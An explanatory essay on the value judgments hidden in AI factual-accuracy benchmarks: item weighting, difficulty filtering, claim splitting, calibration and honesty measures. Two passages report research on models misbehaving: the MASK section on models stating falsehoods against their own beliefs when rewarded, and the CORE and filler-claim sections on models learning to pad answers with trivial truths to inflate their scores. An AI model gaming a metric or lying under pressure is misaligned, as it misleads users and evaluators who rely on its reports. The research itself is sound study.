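# The value judgments behind factual accuracy scores for AI models

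## What does an accuracy score add up?

An accuracy score is a number that sums up how well an AI model's answers agree with the facts. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and people compare them when choosing a model or deciding whether one is fit for use. The models are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and then write text in reply to a request. They write fluently whether or not what they write is true. A reply that asserts something false or unsupported is called a hallucination.

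Evaluators get accuracy scores from benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI testing, follows Raji and colleagues in defining a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability. To test factual knowledge, the dataset is a list of questions, each with a "ground truth" label, the answer that counts as correct. The metric is the rule that turns a model's replies into a number.

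A proposition is something that is true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Evaluators call a proposition a claim when a model's reply asserts it. There are too many propositions to test them all, so every score is based on a selection. Adding up the results also requires deciding how much each one counts, and designers often leave that decision implicit.

### The score as a weighted average

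Most accuracy scores fit one formula:

Score = Σ wᵢ · s(answerᵢ, truthᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

The letter i numbers the items on the test. Answerᵢ is the model's reply to item i, and truthᵢ is the correct answer according to the evaluator's key. The scoring rule s turns that pair into a number, for instance 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The weight wᵢ sets how much item i contributes to the total, and Σ means "add up over all items". Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result on the same scale as s. It also makes only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the score.

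An ordinary percentage gives every question a weight of 1. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns statisticians who build country rankings out of many indicators that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'". It adds that weighting single indicators equally gives more weight to groups that contain more of them. Similarly, if eighty of the hundred questions on a test are about film, then film has eighty per cent of the weight, even if nobody involved thinks film is that important.

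Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, also write a benchmark score as a weighted sum of items. They say the usual uniform average amounts to "implicitly treating every test item as equally valuable". Their economic model separates the weights a designer puts into the score from the weights that express how much society gains from better performance on each item. They call the latter weights "a normative object" and, for their own calculations, base them on a survey of what workers want from AI.

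In an invented example, two models take a test with eight questions on film trivia and two on drug doses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Film trivia (8 questions) | 8 right | 5 right |
| Drug doses (2 questions) | 0 right | 2 right |
| Score if every question counts equally | 80% | 70% |
| Score if the two topics count equally | 50% | 81% |

If every question counts equally, A leads by ten points. If each topic counts equally, B leads by thirty-one, because A's score is the average of 100% and 0%, while B's is the average of 62.5% and 100%. Both calculations are correct, but the second gives each dose question four times the weight of a trivia question. A much smaller difference in weight is enough to change the order. The models tie at 8 points out of 11 when a dose question counts one and a half times as much as a trivia question, and B leads when it counts for more than that.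 So anyone who thinks a dose question matters twice as much as a trivia question should, on these results, prefer B, even though A answered more questions correctly.

Giving topics equal weight, however, makes half the score depend on the two questions about doses, so a lucky guess on one of them moves the score by twenty-five points. A designer who wants doses to count heavily would do better to write more questions about them.

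The example was constructed to make the ranking flip, and real rankings are often more stable. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genetic sequences, ranked forty models on a hundred tasks in thirteen categories, first with equal weight per task and then with equal weight per category. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each does better than the other on some items. Some models in *GENEB* were still sensitive to the choice of weights, and the paper advises against picking a model by a single score.

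Weights can also change unintentionally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that combines results from many benchmarks, using one average score from each. Splitting one of those benchmarks arbitrarily into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same.

### Where the choices enter

Someone has to choose each part of the formula before a score can be calculated, starting with which items go on the test. A proposition left off the test has a weight of zero. When the company Artificial Analysis revised its test of factual knowledge in October 2026, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not got worse.

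A long reply, such as a biography, has no ready-made items to score, so an evaluator has to split the text into claims. "She was born in Warsaw in 1867" can be one claim or two. If the city is right and the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 as one claim and 1 out of 2 as two.

The scoring rule s must set a score for a wrong answer and for an abstention, such as a reply of "I don't know". The weights wᵢ may or may not reflect each item's importance. The value of truthᵢ is only as reliable as the answer key. Facts change, reference works contain mistakes and experts disagree, so someone has to decide which answer counts as correct.

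The weight given to each kind of response can alone decide which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised test just mentioned, covers subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering, and the company publishes three measures from the same set of answers. At the start of November 2026, each measure had a different leader. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals, at 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

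Claude Fable 5.1's net score of 46 and accuracy of 68% imply about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Choosing between them therefore means weighing roughly nine more right answers per hundred from Claude against roughly seventeen fewer wrong ones from Gemini.

Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not correct (wrong, partial or not attempted), rather than by the number of questions. In the formula, a question has weight 1 if the model failed to answer it correctly and weight 0 otherwise, so each model's rate is an average over a different set of questions. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate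 is a sensible measure of what a model does when it lacks the answer, but a poor guide to how often a user will encounter a false answer.

### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

An accuracy score measures how well a model's answers match the truth. People often mistake it for a measure of honesty, but honesty means saying what you believe, so a witness can be honest and still be mistaken.

Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition. A model's "belief" is the answer it gives to a neutral question, provided that it gives the same answer when asked again and its answers to related questions are consistent with it. The researchers then put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood and compare what it says there with its belief. One of their propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020,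 which was 11.4%. A model that gave this figure when simply asked, but a different one when told to write a flattering press release, would be dishonest even though its belief was accurate. If it answered 15% both times, it would be inaccurate but honest.

Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced all 27, so the figures are out of date, but they show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

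Honesty scores involve similar choices. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and the lack of a stable belief both count in the model's favour. These made up about 25 to 35 per cent of responses, depending on the model. A stricter rule that credited only honest statements would lower the scores and might well change the ranking.

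A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A forecaster is well calibrated if their credences match how often the propositions turn out true, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the propositions they give a credence of 0.7 are true. A forecaster who knows very little can still be well calibrated.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability of success for each. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained. The average stated probability was 62%, but the model settled only nine of them, or 10%. Settling nine open conjectures takes considerable ability, so the model was badly calibrated despite being highly capable. Its probabilities still had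 some value in ranking the problems, since a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Because the model chose only problems it rated at 50% or more, the experiment leaves open how it would have done with lower estimates.

Results are more mixed on factual and reasoning questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest ones.

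ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning roughly that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting a credence. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that, some of them with respectable accuracy.

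The Brier score improves with accuracy as well as with calibration. In a study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the most accurate model got 82.7% right and scored 0.103, while a human volunteer got only 70.5% right but scored almost as well, at 0.105. The volunteer's stated probabilities must therefore have been better calibrated than the model's, better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or both.

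### Kinds of value

A value judgment is a judgment that something is good or bad, better or worse, or ought to be the case. "Getting a dose wrong is worse than getting a film title wrong" is a value judgment, whereas "model A answered eight out of ten questions correctly" is a statement of fact. A value judgment may still have excellent reasons behind it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* describes epistemic value as the kind that belongs to cognitive successes such as true belief, knowledge and understanding. These successes are usually useful too, as when true beliefs about local geography get people to work on time, but their usefulness is a separate kind of value. According to *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard complains that people on both sides of the debate confuse "epistemic value" with "the value of the epistemic", by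 which he means the value of knowledge for moral or practical ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* similarly distinguishes cognitive values in science, such as predictive accuracy, scope and simplicity, from "contextual" values, which may be moral, personal, social, political or cultural.

Someone could give the dose questions more weight for practical, moral, political or epistemic reasons. A hospital buying a model for its pharmacists has a practical reason, because they will ask about doses. A moral reason is that a wrong dose can kill a patient. A public body might have a political reason, that a test for a publicly funded service should reflect what the sickest citizens need. A pharmacologist might give an epistemic reason, that someone who grasps how doses work understands a good deal else about the body, whereas knowing a film title doesn't help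 anyone understand anything else. Any of these four reasons could lead to the same weight wᵢ.

Even a score based only on epistemic values involves trade-offs. Veritism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes, holds that accuracy is the only thing of epistemic value for its own sake. Other views add informativeness, understanding or wisdom. Isaac Levi held that an inquirer wants both truth and "relief from agnosticism", which can conflict. "X wins or X does not win" is certain to be true but uninformative, and the more informative "X wins" may be false. Levi allowed a whole family of ways to balance the two aims. A benchmark designer who decides how to score "I don't know" faces much the same question, and has to choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts trade-offs between cognitive values as value judgments too, though ones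 that philosophers of science tend to regard as harmless.

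## Who decides which facts are tested?

Few benchmark designers write down how much each subject should count. Instead, the weights result from rules for choosing questions, such as requiring that a question have one short answer or that current models find it hard. Designers have sensible reasons for these rules, but those reasons have much more to do with running a good test than with how important the facts are to anyone.

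### Misconceptions and trivia

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens if you smash a mirror. They wanted to test for "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model produces because its training text makes them likely. They argued that existing tests probably missed these errors, and they expected larger models to make more of them because larger models reproduce their training text better.

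TruthfulQA tested draft questions on the largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions, and the results guided the writing of 380 more, which were not tested. The best model evaluated answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a human participant with internet access did so for 94%. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful.

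Lin and colleagues then changed one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these questions, though they had done worse on the nearly identical originals. Which result matters to a user depends on how often that user's questions touch on a popular misconception. Lin and colleagues wrote that their questions did not come from a deployed system and might overstate or understate how truthful a model would be in one.

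All 817 questions in TruthfulQA count equally, so a question about how to defend yourself against a suspected vampire affects the score as much as one about how to treat a heart attack. TruthfulQA suggests that false answers about law or health are more likely to deceive people than false answers about proverbs or fairy tales. The models also did badly on just the categories with a real risk of deception, so the lower-risk questions do not explain the poor results.

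TruthfulQA later gained a version that offers one true and one false answer, because a model could do well on an older multiple-choice version by picking the odd one out. Larger models did worse on the test in 2021, but the most capable models now often score highest.

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests recall of isolated facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question needed a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time and could be found by the end of 2023. A second annotator had to reach the same answer independently, and the two annotators' sources had to include at least two different websites. The annotator who wrote the question also looked at four answers from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong.

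These rules aren't about subject matter, but they affect it a good deal. About a third of the answers are dates and another quarter are people's names. Wikipedia was a source for roughly 3,500 of the questions. Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis about television series, games and films, was a source for 410, and British university websites for 154. Presumably nobody at OpenAI decided that fan wikis should count for more than twice as much as British universities. Questions about the date of an episode get through because the answer is easy to state, easy to check and will never change. "Why did the treaty fail?" is excluded because it has no single short answer, and "What is the recommended treatment?" is excluded because the recommendation may change next year.

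Wei and colleagues defended the restriction on the grounds that short answers are easy to grade and long replies with dozens of claims are hard to check. They left open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long replies. Their argument is a good reason to trust the grading, but it gives no reason to think that the average score covers the facts people need.

### Facts that people are paid to know

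Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) kept SimpleQA's short answers in *AA-Omniscience* but wanted to move away from "trivia style" knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* was the original version of the Artificial Analysis test whose three leaderboards each had a different winner. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics.

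The authors gave three reasons for choosing these domains. The domains together accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024 and included 11 of the 20 highest-earning fields. People working in them were quickly adopting language models. The work also depends on getting facts exactly right.

Benchmark designers rarely justify their choice of subjects, and wages are a reasonable stand-in for commercial demand. A company choosing a model for its staff might well want a test built this way. But wages leave out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, and they favor the knowledge of a well-paid profession over that of a badly paid one with as many workers. The wages are also American, while people use the models all over the world. The second reason, adoption, is closer to what a user would care about, since it concerns the work people actually bring to a model.

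None of the three reasons settles how many questions each domain should have or which facts within a domain matter. One of the worked examples that Jackson and colleagues gave their grading model is a question about which county contained a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The question is about law, but very little of what lawyers earn can depend on the answer.

The authors based the questions on official documentation and well-recognised publications, which they judged authoritative, and used the latest editions available. They reasoned that information published for people working in a field is likely to be useful to those people. That is plausible for a manual as a whole, but less so for any one sentence in it. This approach also gives no weight to things that practitioners know but nobody has published.

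A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote questions from the sources, removed ambiguous ones and revised others, and people reviewed the results. For example, the program discarded a question about the exact date the documentation for a version of the programming language Python was last modified. A language model following a company's rules therefore helped choose which facts were tested. The authors acknowledged that GPT-5's phrasing might suit models from the same family.

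The choice of domains affected which model came first. At launch, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest overall, but Grok 4 would have come first on a test of health alone. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Jackson and colleagues concluded that people should choose a model by its results in their own field, which is sound advice if the test has enough questions in that field.

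The full test averages 143 questions per topic, but Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of them, or about 14 per topic. If a model answers around 40% of questions correctly, its score on 14 questions has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is too large to tell most models apart. Artificial Analysis warns against using the public questions to compare domains or topics.

The choice of subjects also affects a broader ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the revised test as one of nine evaluations in the company's Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. Someone who looks only at the index therefore relies in part on a judgment about American wages that they don't see.

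### Languages and countries

All the questions in *AA-Omniscience* are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation.

How much this matters depends on whether models are equally accurate in every language. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open models, which anyone can download, on *TruthfulQA* in English and in professional translations into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The models did best in English and worst in Basque, which has the least text to learn from. The gaps were smaller than the researchers had expected, so an English score is still some guide to accuracy in the other four languages. They also found machine translation good enough for making such tests, so cost is no longer much of a reason to test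 only in English.

Translating a test changes its language but not its choice of facts. One original *TruthfulQA* question asks which relative you are not allowed to marry in California, and a faithful Basque translation still tests knowledge of Californian law. Someone in Bilbao is more likely to ask about Spanish law. To measure a gap in accuracy between countries, a designer would need new questions about each country's laws, institutions and history. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that models performed better across languages on universal knowledge than on questions that depend on context or time. This suggests that the gap between countries may be wider than the gap between languages, though a translated test can't measure the difference.

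A designer who adds languages also has to decide how much each one counts. If Basque is one of five languages that count equally, it makes up a fifth of the score. If languages count by number of speakers, Basque barely affects the score, since it has under a million speakers and Spanish has hundreds of millions. The choice depends on whether the designer wants to treat language communities or individual speakers as equals, which facts about the models can't settle.

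### What filtering for difficulty does to a score

*TruthfulQA*, SimpleQA and *AA-Omniscience* all used models' mistakes to select questions. This was reasonable, because a test that every model passes can't show which one is better. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium gave the same reason, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), for creating Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, as models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests.

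Filtering changes the weights, however, and for SimpleQA's rule the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has a probability q of answering a candidate question correctly, and the annotator looks at four independent answers. The annotator drops the question only if all four are right, so

chance of getting onto the test = 1 − q⁴

A fact that the model gets right half the time has a 94% chance of getting on the test. The chance falls to 34% for a fact it gets right 90% of the time, and to 4% for one it gets right 99% of the time. The facts that models get right most often therefore have very little weight.

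If half the questions in a candidate pool had q = 0.5 and half had q = 0.99, the model would average 74.5% on the whole pool. The same model would average about 52% on the questions that survive the filter. In the real filter, the four answers came from different versions of GPT-4 and, towards the end, one came from the weaker GPT-3.5, but the filter still lowered scores. The 38% that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, scored on SimpleQA therefore does not mean that it got six in ten of its users' factual questions wrong.

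A stricter filter has a larger effect. *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (University of Sydney, 2026) reports that the exam's organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. GPT-4o then scored 2.7%. The filter made a score near zero almost certain, though the score does show that the exam contained many questions GPT-4o couldn't answer.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between models by putting a model used in the filtering at a disadvantage against one that was not. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and a designer keeps only the 100 that A got wrong. If A repeats its answers, it scores 0%. If B can answer 40 of those 100, it scores 40%, even though the two models were equally accurate on the full set.

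Wei and colleagues were aware of the problem and also tested Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 29% of the questions correctly, so the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models. It is harder to say whether the filter put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Claude got 44.5% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, but it declined to answer 35% of the test, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Claude may therefore have scored higher on attempted questions because it skipped questions it was less likely to get right.

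*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) compares the *TruthfulQA* questions that Lin and colleagues filtered using a version of GPT-3 with those they did not filter, and reports that GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered ones. The filter measured difficulty only for that version of GPT-3, which is no longer available, so nobody can use the same method to write new questions of equal difficulty.

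Designers can also filter a test after publishing it, as Artificial Analysis did in October 2026 when it dropped saturated questions. If the dropped questions made up a share r of the old test and a model had answered all of them correctly, its accuracy changes like this:

new accuracy = (old accuracy − r) ÷ (1 − r)

If two models answered all the easy questions correctly, removing those questions, a fifth of the test, lowers their scores from 70% to 62.5% and from 60% to 50%. Their order stays the, same but the gap between them widens from 10 points to 12.5, which is the purpose of removing the questions. The score of a weak model that got all the easy questions wrong can rise, for example from 30% to 37.5%.

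Artificial Analysis publishes the old and new net scores side by side with a note about the change, which keeps careful readers from mistaking the drop for a decline, but someone who compares a September score with a November one without noticing the version number might well make that mistake. A less visible problem is that once a fact leaves the test, nobody checks whether new models still know it, and a model that gets it wrong loses no points.

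### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Researchers at Google have built a test around that last concern, though it contains little factual recall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do simple things every time. Kelly also describes it as a test of reliability in the announcement of 24 November, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026). For example, models have to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them in a picture, or put a list in order. Only 12 of the 544 prompts are about recognising that something never happened or doesn't exist.

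The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the task the same. The researchers collected six answers to every prompt. From these they estimated how often a model would get a single answer right, and how often it would get at least one, or all, of sixteen answers right in a family (four for each prompt).

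| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single answer right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by under 7 points on single answers, and by 29 points when all sixteen answers have to be right. If mistakes were random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4% because its mistakes cluster on a few prompts that it nearly always fails.

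Kelly and colleagues prefer the strictest measure because a company can't hand a task to an automated system that only usually works. That reasoning applies to a process that runs thousands of times unsupervised, but the measure in the middle column is more useful to someone who asks one question and reads the answer.

The researchers selected questions that people find easy but models sometimes fail. At least three out of four human testers had to solve the original prompt in each family, and at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure by a leading model would look absurd, a criterion the researchers call "Shock Value". Each variation had to make at least one model fail too. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks expose models' blind spots and are not a uniform sample of everyday requests. Models would probably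 do better on ordinary easy questions than the table suggests.

Sixteen of the eighteen models in the main comparison came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the filter did not target those models directly. But newer models often share the weaknesses of older ones. In one family of spatial puzzles, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same one of the four prompts, while models rarely failed the other three.

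The results also show that there is no single scale of difficulty. Models tended to do best on the kinds of task where people did worst (a rank correlation of −0.64). People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but they were good at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest tasks. A designer who looks for tasks that people can do and models can't will therefore end up with many prompts that include pictures. In this exam, 58% of the prompts include one, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

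That mix greatly affects what a score means for a particular user. Claude Fable 5.1 got all sixteen answers right in 81.5% of the families on reasoning and language but in only 30.5% of those on vision, so its overall figure of 49.7% is a poor guide for someone who sends it only text or only photographs. The exam has 51 families on vision and 18 on reasoning and language, and the rest cover mathematical and spatial tasks. Giving the four groups equal weight raises Claude Fable 5.1 to about 54%, the largest change for any model, but leaves all eighteen models in the same order.

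## Can true and false claims be counted one by one?

A long reply makes many claims, unlike an answer on SimpleQA. Evaluators usually score a long reply by splitting it into short claims, checking each one against a source such as Wikipedia or a web search, and reporting the share that the source supports. Language models now do most of the splitting and checking, because people are slower and more expensive.

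### From a biography to a percentage

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its best-known form. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and other annotators checked these against English Wikipedia. For a single reply,

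factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's FActScore is the average precision of its replies, leaving out refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Min and colleagues had good reason to use units smaller than a sentence, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Failing every such sentence would give a biography with a few slips much the same score as an invented one.

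One of their stated assumptions is that every atomic fact matters equally. But the final score is an average in which each biography counts equally, so a claim in a ten-claim biography has four times the weight of a claim in a forty-claim one. Irrelevant claims also counted as failures, which lowered PerplexityAI's score because it often copied unrelated search results. Excluding its irrelevant claims would have raised its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

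Biographies suit this method because nearly everything in them is a checkable fact. Other long answers include advice, opinions and hypothetical examples, so for *VERISCORE* (2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer designed a splitter that extracts only verifiable claims. They define these as single events or states, with the details needed to identify them, such as time and place. An earlier splitter had listed "3.2 is a number" as a claim and had split one remark about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with the claim that it is a place. Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists to the earlier splitter's in 93% of comparisons, but they had been told to pick the list with the most verifiable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce.

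### One mistake, several scores

Take the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry". The 1903 prize was in Physics, and the rest is right. One evaluator might find two claims:

1. Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist. (True)
2. Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. (False)

The sentence then scores 50%. Another evaluator might find five:

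1. Marie Curie was Polish-born. (True)
2. Marie Curie was a physicist. (True)
3. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize. (True)
4. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903. (True)
5. The Nobel Prize that Marie Curie won in 1903 was in Chemistry. (False)

Now it scores 80%. A false detail makes the whole claim count as false, and the finer split here leaves fewer other details in that claim.

The score depends on how the fifth claim is worded, because Curie won a second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1911. If the splitter shortened the claim to "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry", all five claims would be true and the sentence would score 100% even though it is false. An evaluator who judged the sentence as a whole would give it 0%.

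| How the evaluator treats the sentence | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| As two claims | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| As five claims | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| As five claims, with the year missing from the last | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Researchers still disagree about the right unit. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue against splitting every sentence, because splitting can distort the meaning and wastes effort on simple statements. Their system checks the parts of a complicated sentence separately but gives the whole sentence one verdict, and one false part fails it. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) keep an assertion together with its details during checking, so that the year is not lost, and then count the assertion and each detail as separate units. This should give the Curie sentence a score of 80%, without the risk of scoring it at 100%. In 157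 biographies written by ChatGPT, their method found 3,565 claims, or 5,622 units if each detail counted separately.

Liu and colleagues compared their scores with human scores. With their main model, the average gap between the two was 8.2 percentage points when they counted details separately and 9.2 when they counted whole claims. But the human scores came from *FActScore*, whose annotators had also counted small units. The result is therefore evidence that the method reproduces that choice of unit, but not that the choice was a good one.

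Splitting usually affects whole tests less than it affects the Curie sentence. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied seven splitting methods to the same biographies, written by twelve models. The methods found between 20.2 and 43.5 claims per biography, and the average scores ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of that range is due to one poor method, which produced claims that weren't in the text, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The other six methods averaged between 33.0% and 35.3%. The methods that found the fewest and the most claims both averaged 33.0%.

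Scores for individual models moved more. GPT-4 scored 54.8% with the coarsest split and 51.1% with the finest. InstructGPT led Alpaca 65B by 0.4 points with the coarsest split but trailed it by 3.9 points with the finest. So changing the method is unlikely to make a very inaccurate model look accurate, but it can change which of two close models ranks higher. Results can also vary when the method stays the same. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same replies twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

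Wanner and colleagues looked to philosophy for a principled rule about when to stop splitting. Bertrand Russell held that an atomic fact is an individual having a property or a relation between individuals, and that all other facts are built from these. The researchers split 21 example sentences by hand according to this definition and gave them to a language model to imitate. The model produced the finest of the seven splits, but it left "April 29, 1980" whole, although the day, month and year could each be wrong. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) also starts from Russell and calls the definition of an atomic claim contentious. Russell's theory is a reason to split further, but it doesn't settle whether a date is one property or three. The smallest claims also tend to lose their context, as happened with Curie's two prizes. *The Warrant Gap* (2026)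 concludes that neither extreme is ideal.

### Padding an answer with easy truths

A model can also raise a reply's precision by adding trivial true claims. Suppose an evaluator counts the Curie sentence as two claims, and the model adds eight truisms such as "Marie Curie was a human being" and "Marie Curie had parents". The score rises from 1 out of 2 to 9 out of 10, even though the mistake about the prize remains. In general, adding n true claims to a reply with S supported claims out of T changes its precision from S ÷ T to (S + n) ÷ (T + n), which is higher unless all T claims were already supported.

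In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models can learn to raise their FActScore by stating the obvious or repeating themselves. Mistral, a small model, scored 54.0% on ordinary biographies. It scored 83.0% after training to write obvious statements and 78.0% after training to repeat itself. GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% by stating the obvious.

Their remedy is to filter the claims before checking them. The filter selects the most informative set in which no claim follows from another, and gives almost no weight to claims that would be true of nearly anyone, such as "this person exists". With the filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, its padded ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's padded biographies fell below 1%.

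The same approach would change the Curie sentence's score again, to 67%. The fifth claim implies the third and fourth, so an evaluator who kept only the most informative claims would have three left, two of them true. Someone also has to decide which claims are too obvious to count, and that depends on the reader, since a chemist already knows that radium is radioactive but a child may not.

Models can learn to pad their answers without anyone intending it. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with five published methods for making models more factual. One method's reward depended mainly on the number and share of supported claims, so a true but irrelevant claim counted as much as a relevant one, and the reward rose with the number of these filler claims. Filler was also common with the other methods, appearing in roughly two fifths of the long replies from every method that produced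 them.

Filtering out claims judged irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general requests. Amatya and colleagues treat these drops as upper limits. In a sample they checked by hand, only 55% of the removed claims were actually irrelevant.

An answer with an important error can also score well if it includes enough other true claims. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long answer that scores well despite the false claim that there are nine planets. This problem is one reason some metrics weight claims by importance.

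### How many facts should an answer contain?

A model can also achieve high precision by saying very little. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the model with the highest precision on biographies usually wrote a single short sentence and averaged 0.4 supported claims per reply. A useful biography also needs recall, meaning it includes a good share of the relevant facts. Calculating that share requires knowing how many relevant facts there are, and nobody has a complete list for a person such as Marie Curie.

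LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, came with a way around this. Their measure, F1@K, replaces the list with a target number of facts, K. If a reply makes T claims and S of them are supported, then

precision P = S ÷ T

recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The last line is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either part is low. A reply with no supported claims scores 0. For a reply with no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K). Beyond K, more supported claims don't raise recall, though they can still raise precision.

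In an invented example, model A is brief and careful, and model B writes more and makes more mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 19 | 35 |
| Precision | 95% | 70% |
| F1@20 | 95% | 82% |
| F1@50 | 54% | 70% |

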